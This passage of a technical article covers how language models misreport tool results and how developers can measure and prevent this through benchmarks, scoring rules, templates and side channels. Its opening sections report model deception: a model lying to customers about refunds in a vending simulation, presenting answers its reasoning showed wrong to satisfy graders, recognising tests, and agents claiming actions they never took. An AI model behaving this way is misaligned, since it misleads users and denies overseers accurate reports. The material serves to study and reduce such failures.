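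Andon Labs, an outside evaluator, found more troubling behavior when Opus 4.6 ran a simulated vending-machine business. The model had promised a customer a $3.50 refund. In its reasoning, it noted that it had not sent the money, considered telling her that the payment had gone through, and rejected this as dishonest. It then considered not replying at all. Andon Labs also reported cases in which the model lied to customers about refunds. Under its instructions, only the final bank balance counted, and Anthropic warns developers to be careful with prompts that push the model toward a single goal. The test didn't include a run under neutral instructions, so it is unclear how much the prompt contributed.

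### Deception, reward or ordinary error

Models may contradict results they have registered because training rewards answers that look complete. An automated grader that can't check every step may score a confident report higher than an honest account of a failure. In about 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8 speculated about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the task. In some of these, it presented an answer that its reasoning had shown to be wrong. Anthropic reviewed more than a million training transcripts from Opus 5 and found a surprising number in which the model stated an uncertain answer confidently or gave a different answer from the one it had decided on.

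To test more directly whether expecting a grader changes what a model writes, Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of being graded in a version of Mythos 5 while it worked on coding tasks. The model then declared less often that it had followed instructions and flagged fewer minor decisions as judgment calls. Its reward also fell. Expecting a grader therefore affects how the model presents its work, but the effects were mostly superficial, and the experiment did not measure false reports.

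Ordinary error explains other cases better. The 491 came from a calculation that overrode the tool result. In another session, Mythos 5 was instructed to search a collection exhaustively, but it made one tool call, said that no relevant papers existed and stopped. Descriptions of its internal activity suggested that it associated the task with running out of tokens, although it had 2.43 million left.

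Describing such errors in terms of intent can make them sound more deliberate than they are. When Mythos 5 described an image that was not in its input, descriptions of its internal activity repeatedly referred to the answer as fabricated. This suggests the model represented its answer as false, but it doesn't explain why the model gave that answer. The deception feature became active during harmless role-play, which is another reason to be cautious about inferring intent.

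The evidence for a general, learned tendency to deceive is weaker. The models usually admitted using leaked information when asked, newer ones disclose more failures without being asked, and Anthropic found no sign that Opus 4.8 was pursuing hidden goals. However, models may behave better when they recognize a test, and in work with the UK AI Security Institute, Opus 5 distinguished real deployment data from imitations with 95% accuracy in paired comparisons. Ordinary error also can't explain why models concealed leaked information more often when the prompt called using it cheating. Reward for looking successful most plausibly explains that result and many false claims of completion, but no experiment has yet shown that it causes models to misreport a tool result.

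## Measuring the last step on its own

A developer needs to know how often a model misreports a result, whatever the cause. Most published benchmark scores don't show this, because they are based on the query, the final state of a database or the answer as a whole.

### What common benchmarks grade

Spider and BIRD are widely used text-to-SQL benchmarks. To score execution, the evaluator runs the model's query and a reference query on the same database and compares the rows they return. The model never has to tell a user what those rows contain. The sales assistant would get full marks for its three-row table even if it then told the manager that the North had brought in 1,248,310.

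Benchmarks for agents usually check what the agent did. In tau-bench and its successor tau2-bench, an agent handles simulated customer-service conversations and can change orders or bookings in a database. According to *Divergent Paths* (2026), a tau2-bench run succeeds when the final database and certain required statements to the customer match the task's specification. An agent that makes the right booking and gives the required information can therefore pass even if it misstates some other price or date.

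### Successful runs that misinformed the customer

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how often tau-bench successes hide such problems. They ran three models on its retail and airline tasks, four times per task, and had GPT-5 check each conversation against six requirements. They call a run a corrupt success if the benchmark passed it but the agent broke at least one of them:

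| Requirement | Does it concern the report to the user? |
|---|---|
| The data the agent states came from its tools | Yes |
| The agent performed the actions it claims | Yes |
| The agent answered every direct question or explained why not | Yes |
| The agent stated the company's rules accurately | Yes, but the source is its instructions, not a tool result |
| The agent followed the company's rules | No |
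| The agent respected the customer's wishes | No |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, depending on the model and domain. The last column below covers only the first requirement:

| Model and domain | Successful runs | Successful runs with no violation | All runs with accurate data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 97% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 99% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 91% |
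| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 91% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 59% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 45% |

Mistral ranked above Kimi in retail on the benchmark, but below it once violations were counted. Mistral made arithmetic errors in refunds and invented flight details. Neither kind of error necessarily changes the final database.

The 27% to 78% range includes other violations besides misreported tool results. Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 corrupt successes in the airline domain by hand. Misreported data made up 5.4% of GPT-5's violations, 17.4% of Kimi's and 28.4% of Mistral's. False claims about actions made up another 18.9%, 2.2% and 14.7%, respectively. In GPT-5's false claims, the agent had often agreed to do something and never made the tool call. At least half of each model's violations involved the company's rules.

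The hand check confirmed 94% to 95% of the cases GPT-5 had flagged, but it covered only flagged cases, so it doesn't show how many violations GPT-5 missed. The data requirement also can't detect omissions. It requires only that everything the agent stated appear in the tool results, so an agent that lists two of three available flights satisfies it.

### Splitting the errors between two steps

A user gets the right answer if the query returns the data the question called for and the model then restates it faithfully. Ignoring luck for the moment,

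P(right answer) ≈ P(right result) × P(faithful answer | right result)

If the query is right 92% of the time and the model restates right results faithfully 95% of the time, the user gets the right answer 87.4% of the time (0.92 × 0.95). Out of 1,000 questions, 80 fail at the query and 46 at the restatement. A benchmark that grades only the query would score the system at 92%.

The last step matters more as queries improve. If 99% of queries were right and the model still restated 95% of correct results accurately, 94.1% of answers would be right. Out of 1,000 questions, 10 would fail at the query and about 50 at the restatement, so further work on the SQL would hardly help.

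It is tempting to get the second factor by dividing overall accuracy by query accuracy, but some answers are right by luck. An answer can be right despite a wrong query, for instance if the model forgets the condition "shipped" in a quarter when every order shipped. It can also be right despite a misquoted table, as nearly half of the faulty Qwen3-8B responses in the study by Yang and colleagues were. The full equation is

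P(right answer) = P(right result) × P(faithful answer | right result) + P(right by luck)

Suppose a test finds that 90% of answers and 92% of queries are right. Dividing the first figure by the second suggests that 97.8% of restatements are faithful. But if 2.6 of the 90 points came from luck, the real figure is 95%, and the estimate leaves out more than half of the restatement errors. The only safe way to find the share of faithful restatements is to measure it directly.

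### Running the test

To measure restatement directly, a developer can take the query out of the test:

1. Save a set of real tool results and confirm that each is correct.
2. Work out from the saved data what a faithful answer to each question must contain.
3. Give the model the question, the call and the saved result, using the same prompt and settings as the real product, and block further tool calls.
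4. Generate several answers for each saved result.
5. Extract the values or claims from each answer and compare them with the saved data.

When a test gives the model a correct tool result, any error in its answer arises in the last step. In other tests, a failure elsewhere can look like a bad restatement. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, studied agents whose harness accepted a tool call and a final answer in the same output. When a model wrote both, the harness delivered the answer and never ran the tool. In one set of runs, this explained 462 of the 469 proprietary-model conversations in which no tool ran. Many of the answers reported invented results, but these were not restatement errors because the models had received no results to restate.

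The second step is easy to get wrong. For the award-travel study, Hoang computed the expected answers by replaying saved searches through the product's own code. In one group of questions, the design in which the model rewrites the table appeared to do better than the side channel, with 59% correct against 52%. Hoang then found three faults in the expected answers and the scoring setup. After those were fixed, the rewriting design scored 48% and the side channel 100%.

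Mistakes of this kind are probably common in benchmarks that generate their tasks automatically. Gurram audited 945 tasks involving calendars, weather, medicine and shopping, and found that the stored solution contradicted the question in 360 of them. In many cases the program that wrote the tasks had picked one random product or date for the question and another for the solution. Scoring by these stored solutions cut the agents' average accuracy from 46.8% to 27.5%. None of 20 changes to the scoring rules, such as how to treat times or averages, shifted accuracy by more than 2.7 points. A developer with limited time should therefore check the expected answers before refining the scoring rules.

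The questions also need clear wording, because answers to ambiguous questions can't be scored fairly. Hoang banned terms such as "red-eye" and used "departing after 9pm" instead. A program also rejected questions whose expected answer was empty or repeated the previous answer, since a model could get those right without doing anything.

Repeated generation is necessary even at temperature 0, where a model's output should in principle be nearly the same each time. In Gurram's study, two identical runs of GPT-4o-mini still received different labels on about 15% of tasks. Those runs included tool calls, so the variation in restatement alone may be smaller.

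### Scoring a table

The simplest measure is value match, which is whether a value in the answer equals the corresponding value in the tool result. The scoring program has to remove differences in format before comparing, so that 1,284,310 matches 1284310. It also needs a rule for rounding, or it will count "about 1.28 million" as an error.

Field fidelity extends this to a whole table:

field fidelity = values reproduced exactly / values in the correct result

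The sales table lists revenue and number of orders for three regions, so the model has six values to reproduce. The program uses the region's name as the key for matching rows. If the model miswrites the North's revenue as 1,248,310 and gets the other five values right, the field fidelity is 5/6, or 83%.

A missing row is harder to score. If the model leaves out the West, all four values in the remaining rows are right. A program that compares only the rows it can match scores the answer 4/4, while dividing by all six values gives 4/6. Hoang's stricter rule gives zero to any answer with the wrong number of rows.

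Even this rule has a gap, which Hoang found in a later audit. If the model drops the West but invents a region called East, the table again has three rows. The program matches the North and the South, finds their four values correct and awards a perfect score. An exact-set rule closes the gap by giving zero for any missing or extra row:

| Answer | Matched rows only | Whole result | Row-count rule | Exact-set rule |
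|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything right | 6/6 | 6/6 | 6/6 | 6/6 |
| One altered value | 5/6 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| West missing | 4/4 | 4/6 | 0 | 0 |
| West replaced by an invented East | 4/4 | 4/6 | 4/4 | 0 |

Rescoring the award-travel answers with the exact-set rule barely changed the side channel's score and slightly lowered the score for rewritten tables, so the published comparison slightly overstated how well rewriting did relative to the side channel.

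Hoang's program also skips fields that are empty in the correct record. If a flight has no listed aircraft type and the model adds one, the score doesn't change. A developer who wants to catch these additions has to score empty fields as well.

Partial credit shows whether a prompt change has reduced the number of wrong values, while the strict score is closer to what a user cares about, which is whether the table is safe to use. Reporting both shows whether a model makes a few errors in many tables or gets a few tables completely wrong.

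### Scoring sentences

A prose answer has no fixed fields, so the evaluator splits it into claims and computes two scores:

claim precision = claims the result supports / all claims in the answer

claim recall = needed facts the answer states correctly / all facts the question needed

Low precision indicates distortion or embellishment, and low recall often indicates omission. For example, the answer "The North led with 1,284,310 from shipped orders, driven by strong demand" makes four claims: the North came first, its revenue was 1,284,310, the figure covers shipped orders, and demand was the cause. The tool result supports the first three, so precision is 3/4. The manager had asked for all three regions' revenue from shipped orders, so the answer needed four facts: the three revenues and the shipped-orders condition. It contains only the North's revenue and the condition, so recall is 2/4.

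A grader that sees only the table would mark the condition "shipped" as unsupported, so it needs the query as well as the result.

Precision and recall both depend on how the evaluator divides the sentence into claims. If the North's rank and revenue counted as one claim, precision would fall from 3/4 to 2/3 with no change in the answer. Comparing models is therefore fair only if the evaluator splits all their answers by the same procedure. Recall also requires someone to decide in advance what the answer should include, which is probably why many faithfulness tests measure only precision.

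Neither score reflects how much harm an error does, so a wrong account balance counts the same as a wrong adjective. Bogavelli and colleagues' scoring instructions for voice agents handle this better because they single out "consequential figures", such as costs, balances, dates and approvals, that the agent presents as fact although no tool returned them.

### Keyword rules

A program is the natural choice for grading numbers and tables, but simple text rules grade sentences badly. Shanto and Ramanan (2026) give an example in *Natural-Language Zero-Knowledge Verification via Skeptical MCP Tools*. They built an assistant that requests cryptographic proofs about clinical data, and graded whether its replies matched what its tools had returned. In one setup, the original grader rated 83.8% of the replies from Qwen 3 32B as faithful, but it checked only the first tool output and couldn't handle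 negation.

The researchers read all 47 replies that the original grader had flagged. Thirty-two were correct error reports that lost credit because they contained the word "submitted", and another eight described successful recoveries from an error. A corrected grader, which handled negation and checked every tool output, rated the model 100% faithful. Its ratings matched the researchers' labels on 150 of 151 flagged replies from several setups. The original grader would have ranked this model below two others, even though there was no real difference in honesty between them.

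The perfect score is slightly too high. In four of the 47 replies, the model omitted the tool's warning that a stored job status might be out of date and presented the status as current.

Keyword rules can also be too lenient. The same researchers found seven replies in which a model claimed a success without calling any tool. Five passed the test for task completion because they contained expected words such as "download" and "proof". The faithfulness grader didn't score them, since there was no tool output to compare them with.

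Gurram found a much larger effect with a rule that looked for words from a reference text. This keyword rule marked Gemini-2.0-Flash correct on 63.4% of tasks, while a program that checked the tool calls and reported values marked the same answers correct on 5.6%. The model had usually run no tool, but its answers passed the keyword rule because they named the right city or event.

### LLM judges and people

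An LLM judge can recognize a faithful paraphrase that a rule would miss. In Soni's benchmark, the two judges jointly overruled the rule-based program on 8.4% of 18,900 labels. The average share of correct answers was 71.1% under the rules alone and 75.0% under majority vote. This four-point difference is larger than the rate of ignored results for 12 of the 19 models, so the choice of grader can matter as much as the errors being counted.

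Researchers often report agreement between graders as kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of labels on which the graders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters because errors are rare. Two graders who each flagged 5% of answers at random would still agree on 90.5% of all answers.

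Soni's judges agreed more with each other (0.77) than either did with the rules (about 0.65). The label closest to restatement was whether a model had ignored a result. The three graders' kappa on that label was only 0.53, although their raw agreement was 86%.

Judges that agree can still miss the same errors. The judge that Yang and colleagues used missed table errors until it had the correct final answer, which a test with saved results can supply.

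*LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek-V3 as a judge of agents that use a large collection of online tools. The judge decided from the record of each run whether the agent had completed its task. It caught eight of the 11 runs in which the agent invented a tool call or a tool's output. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 94%. In one failure, the agent created the requested file without obtaining the information for it, and the judge accepted the file as proof of success.

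The judge's instructions also make a large difference. Gurram compared 17 combinations of judge and prompt with the majority label from three people, and kappa ranged from 0.21 to 0.72. If a developer changes the judge's prompt between two tests, a difference in scores may therefore come from the new prompt rather than the new model.

The human labels were flawed too. Neither people nor models can spot a false restatement without seeing the correct tool result, and the three annotators and the judges had seen only descriptions of the tasks, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai". The annotators agreed closely with one another (0.88), but Gurram examined all 18 cases in which their majority disagreed with the checking program and found that the data supported the program in 16 and the annotators in none, with two unclear. In eight of the 18, the agent had run no tool but described a plausible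 result.

Even a fairly good grader can distort a low error rate. If e is the true share of unfaithful answers, s the share of them that the grader catches and f the share of faithful answers that it wrongly flags, the reported rate is

reported rate = s·e + f·(1 − e)

Suppose 5% of answers are unfaithful and the grader catches 73% of them, as in the 11 runs above, but also flags 5% of the faithful ones. It reports 8.4%, and more than half of its flags are false alarms. A developer who has estimated s and f by hand can solve for the true rate:

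e = (reported rate − f) / (s − f) = (0.084 − 0.05) / (0.73 − 0.05) = 5%

To estimate s, someone has to check a sample of the answers the grader passed as well as those it flagged. It is usually simpler to compare numbers and tables with a program and use the grader only for prose.

### How many answers to test

A test with no errors doesn't show that a model makes none. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce a clean test 5% of the time is the usual upper limit, and it is roughly 3/n:

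| Answers without an error | Error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An assistant that gives 300 faultless answers in a test could still give up to about 100 unfaithful answers a day if it handles 10,000 questions daily. Comparing two versions takes more data. A developer needs about 1,500 independent answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the error rate from 5% to 3%. Testing both versions on the same saved tool results can reduce this number, because both then face equally difficult cases.

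These calculations assume that answers are independent, but answers from the same conversation are not. If the model drops a table row in its second answer, its third may build on the incomplete table. Ferdinand M. (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, studied 66 measures of conversation quality in 202 conversations between people and language models. Many of the measures were correlated from one turn to the next, some very strongly. Of the findings from tests that accounted for this correlation, 28.6% held up in a second set of data, compared with 9.5% of the findings that appeared only when the tests ignored it. The data came from only four users, so the exact figures may not generalize.

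The usual remedy is to treat each conversation as the unit of analysis. Many times over, Hoang drew 24 conversations at random from the 24 in the test, allowing repeats, and recalculated the scores to see how much they varied. The score for rewritten tables was 45.7%, with a 95% interval from 34.8% to 57.2%. Treating the 339 answers as independent would have given an interval of about 40% to 51%, less than half as wide. The 339 answers therefore gave an estimate about as precise as 76 independent answers would have.

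Collecting thirty answers for each of ten saved tables gives 300 answers, but they show little about how the model would restate an eleventh table with more rows or longer numbers. Once a few repeats have shown how much the answers vary, new tables are more informative than further repeats.

The order of the runs also matters, as the sudden jump in the Chicago crime agent's copying accuracy showed. If a developer tests the old prompt on Monday and the new one on Tuesday, a change made by the company that hosts the model can look like an effect of the prompt. Alternating between the two prompts throughout the test avoids this.

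## Delivering values without having the model rewrite them

If tests show that a model miscopies values, the most direct remedy is to stop having it copy them. The model still decides what to show, and ordinary software inserts the values from the stored tool result. Software copies 1,284,310 correctly every time, and it copies 3,000 rows as reliably as three. Developers can divide the work in several ways:

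| Method | What the model writes | What software inserts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | Nothing, or only the choice of template | Every value |
| Placeholders | The prose, with field names in place of values | Every value that has a placeholder |
| Quotation by pointer | The surrounding prose and the location of a passage | The passage, word for word |
| Side channel | Search or filter settings, and perhaps a short comment | The whole table |

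### Fixed templates

A template is a fixed sentence with blanks. For the sales assistant, a developer could write:

```
In [quarter], the [region] brought in [revenue] from [status] orders.
```

Software turns this into "In Q3, the North brought in 1,284,310 from shipped orders." It takes the region and revenue from the result and the quarter and order status from the query, so it can't leave out the condition "shipped", which a model writing the sentence can easily omit.

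The template that Wiseman and colleagues tried on basketball games was 99% accurate, far better than their neural networks. But good templates take a lot of manual work, fit only one subject and can sound robotic, as *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) points out. They suit questions that a developer can anticipate, such as questions about an account balance or a delivery date. If the manager asks something unexpected, there may be no template for the answer.

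### Placeholders in the model's own sentences

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues have the model write a new template for each answer, a method they call SymGen. The model first receives the data as JSON, in which every value has a name:

```
{
  "quarter": "Q3",
  "status": "shipped",
  "north": {"revenue": 1284310, "orders": 8412},
  "south": {"revenue": 948205, "orders": 6077},
  "west": {"revenue": 1102977, "orders": 7350}
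}
```

The prompt tells the model to write a field's name in double braces wherever it would otherwise write the value. This is the syntax of Jinja, a common template language. The model might write:

```
The North led {{ quarter }} with {{ north.revenue }} from {{ status }}
orders, ahead of the West with {{ west.revenue }}.
```

A program then looks up each name and inserts the value, adding commas if the developer wants them:

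> The North led Q3 with 1,284,310 from shipped orders, ahead of the West with 1,102,977.

When the model uses references, it doesn't write the digits of either figure, so it can't swap two of them. Even if the model would predict 1.4 million for the West, the reference produces 1,102,977. However, the method doesn't force the model to use references. The data is in its input, so it can still type a number itself, and a careful developer would have a program reject any draft with digits outside the braces.

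A reference can also contain a calculation. The expression `{{ north.revenue + south.revenue + west.revenue }}` gives 3,335,492 without the model doing the arithmetic. In a test on 200 school math problems with very large numbers, GPT-4 solved 75.0% with such expressions and 64.0% when it did the arithmetic in its own text. On the original problems, which had small numbers, it solved 95% either way.

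The researchers also tested whether references make the writing worse. The table shows BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference text. The models received one or two worked examples. In the last column, GPT-4 first wrote an ordinary answer and then converted it, which takes about twice as many tokens:

| Task and model | Ordinary text | References from the start | References added afterwards |
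|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies of fictional people, GPT-4 | 32.4 | 36.8 | 37.6 |
| Biographies of fictional people, GPT-3.5 | 31.0 | 32.4 | – |
| Basketball reports, GPT-4 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 8.3 |
| Basketball reports, GPT-3.5 | 12.3 | 9.1 | – |

References did not harm the biographies, whose records are short and simple, but they slightly hurt the basketball reports, which draw on much more data. On 32 questions about company finances, the weaker model's share of acceptable answers without examples fell from 94% to 66% with references, while GPT-4's fell from 94% to 88%, a difference of two questions. Both models are long out of date, and current ones probably handle the syntax much better.

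If a reference names a field that doesn't exist, the text shows the word "undefined" instead of a value. This happened in at most 4% of the texts in each writing test. It looks clumsy, but readers can see that something is wrong, which is better than showing them a plausible false number.

The method helped less against overrides than one might expect. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write obituaries of 167 famous scientists, using both real data and versions with altered facts, then extracted the facts and compared them with the data. With references, 71.8% of the facts matched exactly, compared with 69.1% for ordinary text. When the model also received two examples, ordinary text did slightly better, at 79.3% to 78.6%. References protect the values in an answer, but they don't make the model include everything the reader needs. The scores count missing facts as errors, and the researchers suggest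 that texts with references included slightly less information.

### Do references help people find errors?

A reference also records where each number came from, so an application can show the source when the reader points at the number. In basketball reports, annotators judged 99.8% of GPT-3.5's references and 99.5% of GPT-4's to be correct. A simple program that tried to identify the sources afterward, by searching the finished reports for matching values, got only 35% and 46% right, probably because a box score contains the same small numbers many times.

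Even at 99.5% accuracy per reference, about one in seven reports with 30 references will have at least one wrong reference, assuming errors are independent. Some wrong references do no harm because the wrong field happens to contain the same value as the right one.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues then asked 60 people to check basketball summaries against the data. The researchers had added an error to some summaries by swapping one reference for another whose value differed by at most 2. In half of the summaries, participants could hover over a number to see its source.

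With the links, people took 20% less time on average and felt 5% more confident, but they were no more likely to find the errors. The inserted errors were wrong references, which this method can also produce, so the result suggests that developers shouldn't rely on readers to catch them. But each person judged only four summaries, so the study could have missed a small improvement.

### Quoting a passage by its location

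Placeholders work for text as well as numbers. Software can number the sentences of a retrieved document, and the model can give the numbers of the sentences it wants to quote. The software then copies those sentences into the answer. For the note about free delivery in the North, the model would see:

During an eight-week trial of free delivery, orders from returning customers in the North rose by 15%. A holiday promotion that ran at the same time may account for part of the increase.

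If the model points to sentences 1.1 and 1.2, the manager reads them in their original wording. This rules out altered and invented quotations, which the EBU and BBC found in answers about the news.

Quoting the source exactly doesn't rule out omission. If the model points only to 1.1, the quotation leaves out the promotion, and the manager will probably trust the sentence more because it is a quotation. A developer can reduce this risk by making the paragraph the smallest unit the model can quote, which keeps a claim with its caveat but makes answers longer.

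The model also writes the words around the quotation, so it could introduce sentence 1.1 with "Free delivery increased orders across the company", which the quotation doesn't support. Pointers therefore work best when the exact wording matters, as in a contract clause or a safety instruction, and the answer needs little other text.

### Sending the table past the model

Placeholders are impractical for long tables. A table of 74 flights with 15 fields each would need 1,110 of them, and the model could drop a row of placeholders as easily as a row of values. A side channel avoids this by sending the records directly from the tool to the user's screen.

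Many chat applications already stream the model's answer to the browser as the model writes it, often through Server-Sent Events, a web standard for streaming messages. The same connection can carry the tool's records in a separate type of message, which the application displays as a table. In the award-travel agent that Hoang studied, the model receives only the number of results and the search settings.

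Before the multi-turn comparison, Hoang tested this approach on single answers in a paper for a workshop at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. Hoang used 50 queries with saved flight data and delivered each result in four ways, for 200 trials. The model wrote the flights itself in three of the four, first as Markdown, then as a block of JSON, and then through the provider's `response_schema` feature, which forces the output to follow a schema. In the fourth, software sent the records over a side channel. The model received the flight list and a fixed instruction to present it, so it didn't have to interpret a user's request.

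The three formats that the model wrote were about equally accurate, with an average field fidelity of 0.87 to 0.89, meaning that 11% to 13% of cells counted as corrupted. The errors included wrong times, shortened names and missing rows. Some do much more harm than others, since a traveler can cope with an abbreviated airline name but not with a wrong departure time. This study also introduced the rule that a table with the wrong number of rows scores zero, so a few shortened tables may account for much of the measured corruption.

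The formats differed most on the largest results. The model silently cut some tables short, and some responses stopped streaming before the answer was complete. Only `response_schema` delivered these results in full, with 1.5 times the latency.

The side channel delivered every field exactly, and Markdown took 3.8 times as long. The perfect score is guaranteed because the software displays the same records that the scoring program treats as correct. It shows that the records reached the screen unchanged, but not whether they were the flights the user wanted. Hoang's later study included users' requests, and the side channel still did far better.

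### Why a valid schema doesn't make the values right

Developers sometimes expect a schema to solve this problem, but `response_schema` was no more accurate overall than Markdown. The reason lies in how software enforces a schema. Before the model produces each token, the software rules out every token that would break the format and rescales the probabilities of the rest:

p′(token) = p(token) / Z if the schema allows the token, and 0 otherwise

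Here Z is the total probability of all allowed tokens. Suppose a model that writes one digit per token has written the first two digits of 1284310. The correct next digit is 8, and a 4 would lead to the wrong figure 1248310. The schema requires an integer, so it excludes answers like "about a million" but allows both 8 and 4. Dividing both probabilities by Z leaves their ratio unchanged.

In some cases, enforcing a schema makes the values less accurate. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, gave a model with 1.5 billion parameters 200 requests to schedule a meeting. All 200 outputs had the right format whether the prompt merely asked for JSON or software enforced the format, but the share with the right content fell from 91.5% to 48.0% with enforcement. Of the 104 failures with enforcement, 102 had only the duration wrong. In one, the user asked for a 30-minute meeting and the model wrote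 180, which a calendar program would accept.

Ray also ran three small models on a broader set of tasks, generating 15,000 outputs in all:

| Result | JSON requested in the prompt | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid format | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Valid format and right answer | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid format but wrong answer | 49.5% | 88.9% |

Enforcing the schema barely changed the share of usable, correct outputs. It mostly turned outputs that software would have rejected into wrong answers that software would accept, so a developer who monitored only format errors would see a large improvement.

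These results come from models with at most 3 billion parameters, and one of those models became more accurate with an enforced schema. Ray doesn't claim that the effect persists in large models. The tasks didn't involve restating tool results, although copying a duration from a request into a field is a similar operation. Ray recommends letting the model solve the task freely, then having software put the finished answer into the required format.

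Schemas can also interfere with tool calls. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes models that stop calling tools when they have to produce structured output. Hoang similarly observed that the model in the rewriting design sometimes produced a valid object reporting that it was searching, without starting the search. After several fixes, 9.7% of searches in that design still did not run.

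A schema can protect values if it lists them. For the sales question, software could build a schema from each result and allow only 1284310, 948205 and 1102977 in the revenue field. As with placeholders, the model then couldn't swap digits, but it could still choose the South's figure for the North.

### What frameworks and the Model Context Protocol offer

Several agent frameworks have added side channels, including LangGraph in 2024 and the Vercel AI SDK in 2025. These channels are still optional in all six frameworks Hoang surveyed in July 2026, including those from OpenAI, Microsoft and CrewAI.

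The frameworks' public explanations are about display, not accuracy. The same is true of a talk by two Anthropic engineers, described in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Anthropic's Lessons from Building MCP Apps* (2026). The talk starts from the idea that it is wasteful to have a model turn weather data into text token by token.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting models to tools. According to its tool specification, a result can contain ordinary content, such as text and images, and a separate field called `structuredContent` for JSON data. A server can also label content with its intended audience, as in the example of an image labeled "user" (Model Context Protocol, 2025). But the protocol doesn't prescribe how an application presents results. It also recommends that servers repeat the structured data as text so that older software can read it, and a model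 that receives this text can still miscopy it.

MCP Apps, an extension of the protocol, lets a tool supply a small interface, such as a table or chart, that appears inside the chat. Its documentation describes `content` as text for the model and `structuredContent` as data for the interface. Applications don't all follow this division. goose's *5 tips building mcp apps* (2026), a guide from an open-source agent project, tells developers that the model doesn't see `structuredContent`. In ChatGPT it does, according to OpenAI's *Reference*. A preview version of the Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Patterns* gives a third rule:

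| Part of the result | goose | MCP Apps preview | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| `content` | The model sees it | Model and interface see it | Model and interface see it |
| `structuredContent` | Only the interface sees it | The model sees it only if `content` is empty | Model and interface see it |
| `_meta` | – | Only the interface sees it | Only the interface sees it |

A developer who wants to keep a table away from the model in ChatGPT therefore has to put it in `_meta`, but this may fail in other applications. In *MCP Apps*, a bug report on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user found that Cursor removed `_meta` before the data reached the interface, while Claude Desktop and VS Code passed it on. Developers should test each application they support instead of relying on the field names.

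Some applications can't display an interface, only text. The documentation for the Model Context Protocol's Python software warns against returning an empty placeholder such as "[Rendered UI]", because text-only users and the model would learn nothing from it. The server's own code can write a useful sentence instead. In one of OpenAI's examples, the code inserts the number of results into the fixed template "Found … results".

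A tool can also store its data and return a handle, a short identifier that the model passes to the next tool. The Model Context Protocol (2026) removed built-in sessions from the standard in July and recommended handles for servers that need to keep data between calls. If the sales assistant stored its table under a handle, a charting tool could read the original rows, and the model would have to copy only the handle. The model can miscopy a handle too, but if handles are long and random, a miscopied one will almost certainly not match any stored data. The protocol recommends returning an error in that case so the model can try again, whereas a miscopied revenue figure causes no error.

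### Errors that remain

The software inserts whatever value the model references, even if it is the wrong one. If the model writes "The North brought in {{ south.revenue }}", the manager sees the South's revenue, 948,205, reported as the North's. A developer can prevent this mistake by having a single reference insert both the region's name and its revenue, so that both always come from the same row.

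With a side channel, the equivalent mistake is a wrong filter. Hoang compared the filter settings that four models chose with the correct ones:

| Model | Answers with different settings | Share of those that still selected the right rows |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.6% | 41% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.2% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.2% | 82% |

Many of the differences were harmless. For example, a filter for afternoon flights can start at 12:00 or 12:01 without changing the result if no flight leaves exactly at noon. When a filter does select the wrong rows, the table still looks normal. The application can make the mistake easier to spot by printing the filter's settings above the table, for instance "Departures from 12:00 to 17:59, 11 flights". It should generate this caption from the filter itself, because a caption written by the model could also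 be wrong. For the sales table, such a caption would also preserve "shipped orders only".

If the model comments on a table it has seen, its prose can contradict the table. The manager might read that the North brought in 1,248,310 directly above a row that shows 1,284,310. This is better than seeing only the wrong figure, since she can notice the conflict, but many readers won't compare the two. The preview documentation for MCP Apps gives an example with a chart of third-quarter revenue by region, in which the tool tells the model that the user can see the chart and adds "do not describe the chart contents in your response."

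Keeping the data from the model prevents such contradictions but also keeps it from answering questions about the data. If the manager then asks why the West is behind the North, the model doesn't have the figures it needs to answer. MCP Apps offers a partial solution. According to the published version of the Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Patterns*, the interface can send the model a summary of what the user is looking at, such as the number of items in a shopping cart and their total cost. Software calculates these figures, but the model can still misstate them in its reply.

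Answers that require interpretation are the hardest to protect from error. If the manager asks which region is doing best, the answer could be the North, which has the highest revenue, or the South, which earns more per order (156.03 compared with 152.68). Software can calculate and insert these numbers, but the model has to decide which of them answers the question. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues note that the text around a correct reference can still be wrong. For example, a model could write "Strong demand lifted the North to {{ north.revenue }}", giving the exact figure but an invented cause. For such questions, a developer can send the table over a side channel and require placeholders in the commentary, but the words between the placeholders still need to be checked.

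## Checking answers before they are sent, and training models to be faithful

Some answers have to be in the model's own words, because the user wants a reason, a comparison or a summary of a long document. An application can still compare the draft with the stored tool result before sending it. The comparison that takes the least compute checks only numbers and needs no second model.

### Checking the numbers

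For the sales assistant, a number check could work like this:

1. Extract every number from the draft, including numbers in words, such as "three regions".
2. Convert each one to a plain value a and note u, the place value of its last written digit. "1.28 million" becomes 1,280,000, with u = 10,000.
3. List the allowed values: every cell of the result, every number in the question and the query, and the outcomes of a few permitted computations, such as the row count, column totals and differences between two regions.
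4. Accept a if some allowed value v satisfies |a − v| ≤ u/2.
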